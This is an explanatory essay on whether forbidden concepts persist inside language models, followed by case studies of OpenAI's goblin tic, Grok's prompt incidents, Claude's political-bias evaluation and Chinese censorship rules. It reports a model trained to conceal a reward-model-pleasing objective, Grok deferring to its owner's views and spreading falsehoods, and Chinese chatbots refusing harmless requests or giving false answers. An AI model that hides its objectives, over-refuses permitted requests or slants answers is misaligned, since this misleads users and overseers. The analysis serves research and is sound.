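Suppose the bank's assistant goes a day without mentioning the lawsuit. The transcripts can't show whether the concept of the lawsuit still affected how the model computed its replies. If it did, it might slant replies that never mention the lawsuit, or the assistant might mention the lawsuit when a customer asks in an unusual way. Researchers have therefore looked for banned concepts in the activations of models whose outputs comply with the ban.

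### What a linear probe measures

The usual tool is the linear probe, which the erasure experiments used to find gender. To build one for white bears, a researcher records the activation vector *h* at some layer for texts about white bears and for similar texts without them, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$f(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

is close to 1 for the texts about white bears and close to 0 for the others. If the probe also scores well on new texts, the layer contains information that separates the two kinds.

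A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, since a network can carry information from layer to layer without it affecting the next word. A probe for white bears may also be detecting something that accompanies them, such as snow. The same weakness is behind the proof that removing a concept with probes can fail. Nor can a high score be used to distinguish a model that is about to write about white bears from one that has only read the words. This is a serious problem for studying bans, because a ban usually names the forbidden concept.

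### Seventeen forbidden concepts

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, and the thought kept coming back. Wegner later proposed that this ironic rebound happens because people must keep checking for the thought in order to avoid it, which brings it to mind.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, and wrote eight requests for each, such as "Describe an arctic environment". Each request came in five versions. The table shows how many of the model's texts named the concept and how close they were to it in meaning.

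| Version | Added instruction | Texts naming the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Requested | Include white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Banned | Do not mention white bear | 0% | 0.284 |
| Banned by description | Do not mention a large white arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 |
| Unrelated ban | Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The two zeros result from the analysis, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that broke a ban in order to study successful suppression. The direct ban has only 375 texts, while the other three versions have 408 each. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the ban failed 8.1% of the time, barely better than the 10.0% for a prompt that didn't mention the concept.

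Among matched pairs, texts written under the ban were closer to the concept than texts written without it, by an average of 0.012. The effect is small, with a Cohen's *d* (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) of 0.23. If the differences follow a bell curve, the text written under the ban was closer in about 59% of pairs. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of texts that avoid the term "self-harm" but discuss crisis management and psychiatric care.

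It is unclear how much of this drift comes from banning the concept in particular. Texts written under the unrelated ban were even closer to the concept, by another 0.0115, but about an eighth of them name it, and the exclusion rule removed such texts only from the versions that banned the concept. The rule also distorts the comparison with the absent version, where a tenth of the texts name the concept, so the drift could be larger than 0.012. Excluding every text that names the concept from all five versions would make the comparisons fair.

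### How much of the signal is the word itself

The probes had little trouble finding banned concepts. The table gives their average scores at the words associated with the concept.

| Layer | Absent | Banned | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

Layer 0 holds the vectors for the input tokens before any attention, so they can't reflect whether the prompt requests or forbids white bears, yet the probe scores 0.802 for both. The difference between the banned and absent conditions is 0.583 at layer 0 and 0.588 at the last layer. Most of what the probe detects at these positions could therefore be the words "white bear" in the prompt.

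Ramnauth and Scassellati anticipated this objection and included the ban by description, which never names the concept. On three models, they averaged the activations over all tokens and the probe scores over all layers:

| Model | Absent | Banned by description | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

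This shows that the name isn't the whole explanation, but a description also contains words that hint at the concept, such as "arctic". On Mistral, the gap between the description and the absent version was largest at layer 0, where the vectors still represent separate words. On Gemma, it was largest at the last layer, which is better evidence that the model had combined the words into the concept.

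Overall, requested concepts scored highest, banned ones lower and absent ones much lower. The results therefore did not generally show the strong form of ironic rebound, in which banning a concept makes it more prominent than requesting it does. In some early layers, however, banned concepts scored higher than requested ones, most clearly when the probe read only the last token. At layer 3, this probe scored 0.667 for banned concepts and 0.366 for requested ones. The sample prompts suggest that the concept's position explains this. The ban ends with the words "white bear", while the request continues with "in the description", so the last token of the ban is right next to the concept. In deeper layers, the last-token score faded for banned concepts but not for requested ones.

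### ReboundBench and its baseline

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that rebound is common. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts that name a topic, ban a word and then add distracting text before the model continues. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals, bans "sheep" and then adds text about cows and pigs. The distracting text is up to 1,024 tokens long and consists of text related to the topic, grammatical filler or repetition. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to two models with 20 billion weights.

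They measured the probability *p* of the banned word after a distractor of relative length ℓ, and compared it with the average after the longest 5% of distractors:

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(\ell) - \text{average of } \log_2 p \text{ after the longest distractors}$$

Each unit, or bit, represents a doubling of the probability, and Mann and colleagues count any positive value as rebound. Suppose a model gives "sheep" a probability of 0.01 when asked about farm animals, 0.002 when the prompt adds the ban, and 0.00002 after a thousand more tokens. The formula gives 6.6 bits of rebound, even though the ban reduced the word's probability by 80%.

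A positive value therefore shows only that the word is more likely soon after the ban than long after it. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so a prompt that recommended sheep might give the same result. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares the ban with a neutral prompt of the same length, which would show whether the ban makes the word more likely than the neutral prompt does. However, the rebound results they report use the measure that compares soon after the ban with long after it.

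Eight of the nine models showed clear rebound by this measure. In the ninth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rebound was tiny or negative. Related text is supposed to cause the most rebound and repetition the least. In the detailed results, related text had the largest total effect on five models, and repetition had the smallest on six. Mann and colleagues also write that rebound grows with longer distractors, but in the eight models that showed clear rebound, it fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of distractor lengths.

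Their circuit analysis goes further than a probe by intervening in the model. They disabled each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time, and recorded how the banned word's probability changed. About 27% of the heads raised it, 30% lowered it and 44% had little effect. Only 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. These heads may be copying recent words rather than responding to the ban. Testing this would require disabling them in prompts that mention the word without forbidding it.

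### The same question with and without the ban

For a developer, the natural baseline is the same request without the ban. Rana used this baseline in the experiment that told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to give the obvious one-word answer. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability on only about 16% of all the questions, whether or not the model obeyed.

The disagreement over rebound is thus mostly one about baselines:

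| | Ban compared with | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | A request for the concept | Probe score | Lower under the ban |
| Mann and colleagues | The same ban, long before | Probability of the word | Higher soon after the ban, in eight models of nine |
| Rana | The same question without a ban | Probability of the word | Higher with the ban on 16% of questions |

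The models differ too. Several of Mann and colleagues' models, such as GPT-2, had no instruction tuning, so there is little reason to expect a ban to work on them. A probe score also differs from the probability that a model will write a word. Rana applied Qwen's final output step to each intermediate layer at the position where the model chooses its answer. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 (the last is layer 27), even though the ban had named the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes, however, could find a banned concept in the first few layers of Llama. Information about a word can evidently be present many layers before the model becomes likely to write it.

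Rana then located where the ban takes effect. Successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27, where the word's probability kept rising in failures but peaked and then fell in successes. In successes, replacing the activations in these layers with those from a run without the ban raised the word's probability by up to 0.38. The same replacement in early layers had no effect.

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. Ramnauth and Scassellati found individual heads that attended more to the concept's words under a ban than under a request, although average attention was slightly lower under the ban. Their results don't show that these heads keep the concept active or make the model mention it.

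### Writing one sentence while not thinking about a word

A test from Anthropic reduces the problem of the word in the prompt by taking measurements while the model writes a sentence that doesn't contain the word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models had to copy out a given sentence and nothing else. The prompt also told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. The copied sentence is the same in both cases.

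For each token of the sentence, the researchers compared the model's activation *h* with a vector *v* for the word, which they had obtained from the model's activations in other prompts. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions match:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{\langle h, v \rangle}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

The baseline used vectors for words unrelated to the prompt. All nine production models tested represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most of them, the representation was still above the baseline when they were told not to think about the word. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation returned to the baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the output. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline in that layer.

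Replacing the two instructions with the statements "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none, so the word "don't" alone doesn't explain the difference between the instructions. Earlier and less capable models usually showed a larger difference between the two instructions than later ones, so better control of the output doesn't necessarily mean that less of the concept remains inside the model.

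This leaves open whether forbidding a thought is worse than merely mentioning it. Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made that comparison on three Claude 4.5 models with the same kind of copying task. It uses the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation at position *t* alters the final layer at that position or a later one, *t′*, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

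$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by *J_ℓ* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers counted how often the target scored highest at any layer while the model copied the sentence.

Without any mention of the target, this almost never happened. When the prompt named the target with no instruction attached, it happened in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Forbidding the model to think about the target left the rate about where a bare mention did. Telling it that the target was irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that of a bare mention, on every model. (This pattern held when the target was a member of a category or the answer to a sum, but not in a harder task that involved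 counting characters.)

So the prohibition itself seems to have little effect, good or bad, and nearly all the activation comes from naming the concept. A bank could try telling its assistant that the lawsuit is irrelevant to customers' questions, instead of ordering it not to think about the lawsuit. Nobody has shown that this wording reduces mentions. The experiment measured activations while a model copied a sentence, a task in which mentions hardly ever occur.

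### Does a model need the concept to avoid it?

Someone following the instruction "don't mention the lawsuit" has to recognise when a reply is heading towards the lawsuit. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that models may need to keep a forbidden concept for the same reason. If so, finding the concept in a model that follows the instruction doesn't show that suppression has failed, and trying to remove it could make the model mention the concept more often.

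Their experiments can't settle this because they only measure activations. The obvious test would be to keep the ban in the prompt, remove the concept from the activations, and count how often the model mentions it. Rana's replacement of late activations is fairly close to this test, but it reverses the ban's whole effect at that point in the model rather than removing only the concept.

In the Taboo experiment, Gemma broke the rules much more often when Candussio and colleagues steered it away from the forbidden concepts than when they gave it an instruction, but its descriptions were easier to guess (21.1% against 11.3%). They think that steering preserves associations that help to describe the word. A simpler explanation is that over 40% of the steered descriptions broke the rules, and forbidden words make good clues. Under either explanation, the result suggests that weakening a concept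 inside the model did not reliably keep the word out of the text. However, the steering may have used the wrong direction, since a direction that responds to a word doesn't always control whether the model writes it.

### Models trained to keep something to themselves

All these results concern bans in the prompt. Comparable measurements on models fine-tuned to suppress a concept are scarce, and none of these studies probed both a model trained to avoid a concept and a model prompted to avoid the same one. In the experiments on hiding gender, the nearest evidence comes from the model that Nag and colleagues trained without the format loss. Its token probabilities often revealed a gender that its text left out, but those probabilities are measured at the output, not inside the network.

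*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after post-training, the general fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. Both versions were told not to think about one of 40 concepts while copying a sentence. Both copied the sentence perfectly, but for both, the concept was among the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial. General training in following instructions hadn't taught the model to clear a forbidden concept from its activations.

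The other case is a model that researchers had trained to please biased reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that this was its objective. At the start of its replies, the Jacobian lens listed "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words, even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. In a comparison model without this objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. Training a model to conceal something evidently doesn't necessarily remove it from the activations. But this training also gave the model the objective, so the case differs from that of a bank that wants its assistant to stop discussing a topic.

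The result also depended on the method. The logit lens, an older method, applies the output step directly to intermediate activations, as Rana did. It showed neither word in the same model at the same positions, so a developer who had used only the logit lens would have seen no cause for concern.

Fine-tuning would allow a cleaner test than prompting, because the input doesn't have to name the restricted concept. A researcher could ask the bank's fine-tuned assistant about mortgage fees without mentioning the lawsuit. If a probe detected the lawsuit more strongly in the assistant's activations than in the original model's, a mention in the prompt couldn't be the reason.

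## What deployed systems show

The experiments so far mostly changed one thing at a time. Companies that run public chatbots often change the training, the system prompt and the filters within months of each other, and they choose what to publish. Their products can still show things a small experiment would miss, such as a habit that grows over several model generations. But without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much effect any single change had.

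### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, then ChatGPT's newest model, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the model's launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company didn't find this especially alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

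The increase was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select. Its system prompt called for playful language, but the part OpenAI has published doesn't mention any creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them, which OpenAI had not intended.

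The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without that prompt grew by nearly the same proportion. This similar growth is compatible with the concentration of mentions in Nerdy responses. For example, if mentions rose from 2% to 6% of responses with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it, both rates would triple, but Nerdy responses, at 2.5% of the total, would still account for about 72% of the mentions.

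OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop in which the reward makes the model use the word more often, some of the model's answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on those examples makes the word more likely everywhere. The supervised data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found most uses of "frog" legitimate.

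In the experiments on inoculation prompting, by contrast, most of the trained behaviour stayed tied to the training prompt. This may be because an inoculation prompt contains an explicit instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, whereas the Nerdy prompt contained an instruction to be playful and the model learned to mention goblins during training. OpenAI reports no test of this explanation.

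OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of creatures such as goblins and gremlins dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentioning creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

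OpenAI employees immediately noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures when they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction appears twice in the prompt OpenAI posted online. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and also bans all other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The exception allows the model to help with tasks that involve animals, such as writing software for a zoo.

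The case shows that training can spread a habit well beyond the prompt it was meant for, and that correcting it can be slow. Several months passed between the first complaints and the discovery of the cause, and by then the next model was in training. An instruction in the prompt was quick to add, but it affects only the products that include it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who want the model to mention the creatures again.

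OpenAI published no measure of how well the instruction works or of its side effects. The controlled tests of "do not mention" instructions give some reason to expect an effect, but they used other models and topics. Counting mentions of goblins in Codex before and after the change wouldn't be conclusive, because the story became a meme and users presumably started typing the word themselves. A better test would use OpenAI's command to run the same coding tasks with and without the instruction, then compare the number of creature mentions and the quality of the code.

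### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X. For several hours in May 2025, it answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI explained that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May. In the statement that IT-Online quotes, the company says the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. xAI disclosed neither the exact wording nor who was responsible. Neowin reports that the change had bypassed xAI's usual review of prompts.

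This instruction added a topic instead of suppressing one, but it worked the same way as a ban. A few words in a shared prompt affected replies to many unrelated questions within hours. One person could make the change, whereas altering the weights would have required at least a training run and a new release.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for incidents around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February, Grok had briefly censored certain sources. xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too.

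In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI updated its prompt. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about system prompts, at first suspected two instructions in the published version, one to assume that media viewpoints are biased and the other not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

xAI's own post-mortem, published within days, blamed different lines. They included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which did not appear in any prompt that xAI had published. Outsiders who relied on the published prompt therefore couldn't have found the cause that xAI later named. They can't easily verify xAI's explanation either. That would take the full prompt, the same version of the model and a set of the original posts, so that someone could remove one line at a time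 and see which removal stops the remarks.

Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubts that the prompt alone could be responsible, because a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism. If he is right, xAI's training had left the behaviour easy to trigger, and the new lines triggered it. This would fit Wolf and colleagues' theory that a prompt amplifies behaviour the model already has some probability of producing.

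xAI undid the damage by editing prompts again. The Decoder (2025) reported that it reversed changes to Grok's prompt after racist responses. But deleting the lines did not remove everything they had caused. When users asked Grok 4, released in the same week, for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A prompt is easy to reverse only while its effects stay inside the conversation. Once the output is on the web, a model with a search tool can read it back in.

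When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic, to align its answer with theirs. xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another line told it not to trust or search for outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to this line, which suggests that the first version was not enough. The statement that Willison quotes gives no figures for how often Grok consulted Musk's views before or after the change.

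### Claude on political topics

Anthropic uses both prompting and instruction fine-tuning to keep Claude's answers on politics balanced. The target concept is any political leaning of the model's own, and the main task is to help people with political questions, including requests to argue for one side.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that match written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The system prompt on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, adds instructions such as using neutral terms and not offering unsolicited political opinions. Developers who build products on Claude can configure it to express other views, within Anthropic's usage policy.

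To test the result, Anthropic sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low on even-handedness.

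| Model | System prompt during the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal. It also measured how often answers acknowledge the opposing view, and the four highest rates ranged from 31% for Llama 4 to 46% for Opus 4.1. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% of requests for Llama 4. Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% and Opus 4.1 refused 5%.

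These scores can't be used to separate the effect of training from that of the prompt, because both Claude models had character training and a system prompt. Anthropic writes that system prompts can make a substantial difference, but gives no figure. The model with the highest score had no system prompt and the one with the lowest did, so a prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score. Separating the two effects would take four runs, testing a model with and without the prompt both before and after character training. Outsiders can do the two runs on the trained model, because Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions, and developers can use Claude without the Claude.ai prompt.

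A Claude model graded both Claude's answers and those of its rivals, which might have favoured Claude. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with the Claude grader on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that the two graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Graders have to decide whether a polite evasion counts as balance. Designers of unlearning benchmarks face a similar choice about whether a refusal counts as forgetting.

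The evaluation mostly covers US politics and single replies, so it doesn't show whether Claude stays balanced through a long argument with a user. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a good result then. Fortune (2025) connects the publication to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), an executive order required companies doing business with the government to offer chatbots free of political bias, but its definition of bias favoured the government's own positions on contested issues. But Anthropic ranked two competitors above itself, which a company that only wanted to look good would hardly have done. Fortune (2026) still cited a score of 94% the following August.

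### China's limits on refusing too little and too much

The Chinese authorities ask for two measurements of a chatbot's refusals, one for questions it should refuse and one for questions it should answer. Both first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) repeats them in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud.

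| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the question bank | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Topics | 17 risks, such as inciting subversion of the state, separatism and discrimination | China's political system, history, ethnicity and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health |
| Questions drawn for the test | At least 300 | At least 300 |
| Refusal rate | At least 95% | At most 5% |

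The two limits are analogous to concept accuracy and main-task accuracy. A chatbot that refuses every question in both banks meets the first limit but fails the second. Questions about China's political system or its ethnic groups can belong in either bank, so a filter that blocks questions by keyword would have trouble meeting both limits.

With 300 questions, a model passes the first test if it refuses at least 285. A model that would refuse 93% of such questions in the long run still has about a one in ten chance of passing. The choice of questions is probably a larger source of uncertainty, because each provider assembles its own question bank. The 2024 document also allows providers to carry out the assessment themselves.

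The 2024 document states the two limits in its main text, but the 2025 standard moves them to an appendix marked "for reference". The main text of the 2025 standard requires only that a service refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. The limits may still be just as important in practice, because the appendix describes how to assess whether a service complies.

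Neither limit measures whether the answers are true or complete. A model that gives only the official account in response to a question about Chinese history still counts as having answered it. A separate rule requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks, including harming the nation's image. Providers therefore have a reason to train models to give answers acceptable to the state, as well as to refuse.

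Both documents list instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to correct problems found in a running service, but neither specifies a method for refusing. The 90% rule applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a system prompt could help a provider meet it but a filter on finished answers shouldn't. Providers must also check what users type, using methods such as keyword lists and classifiers.

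CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates these standards, says it is unclear how closely companies will follow them as they rush to build new models. Companies must, however, register a generative AI service before launching it publicly, and 611 services had registered by November 2025, according to the research institute CEIAS.

### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

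Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured refusals by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events and people that the Chinese government has censored online, as well as 30 less sensitive topics.

| Model | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
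| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 0% to 2.8% |

These rates can't be compared with the 95% in the standard, because Pan and Xu did not separate questions a model should refuse from questions it should answer. A program identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" in short answers, and its results agreed with human and model judgments more than 90% of the time.

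Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Llama similarly invented a British actor after it was trained to forget Harry Potter. A false answer is worse for the user than a refusal, which at least shows that something is missing. But a false answer isn't proof of censorship, since models also make things up on subjects they have little information about.

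Refusals can also extend to harmless requests. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data could explain the differences. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the data played a part. But language affected refusals much less than the country where a model was developed, and the gap between countries was much smaller on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. These results fit the view that regulation affects refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational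 and doesn't establish that the rules caused the refusals.

The training data may also slant answers that a model doesn't refuse. Fortune describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million documents connected with China's state-coordinated media in an open training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, though presumably no Chinese regulator had asked for this. Models from outside China also refuse political requests. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested requests for flyers and poems critical of governments. It warns that applications built on many major models may be spreading restrictions that reflect what particular governments want.

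A refusal in a chat window can come from a filter outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and counted only blocks by such filters.

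| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) |

Some filters acted on the question, some on the search results and some on the answer. In one case, Qwen generated an answer stating that Xi Jinping is the leader of China, and the full answer reached the user's computer before the service replaced it with an error message. In DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones.

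Filters on questions were very consistent, and four of the services blocked the same questions in all five attempts. Filters on answers were less consistent. Across services and languages, 349 questions triggered one at least once, but only 29 did so every time. This is expected when a model words its answer differently on each attempt. Ablove and colleagues think Chinese companies use filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy a strictly enforced law.

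The two studies' similar figures for DeepSeek, about 36% and 37%, are a coincidence. Pan and Xu counted refusals through the programming interface, while Ablove and colleagues counted blocks on the website, and the two groups used different questions. A user who sees an apology can't tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced it. If a model's weights are open, researchers can run it on their own computers without the company's prompt or filters. Any refusals that remain must come from the weights, although this wouldn't show whether pre-training or later fine-tuning caused them.
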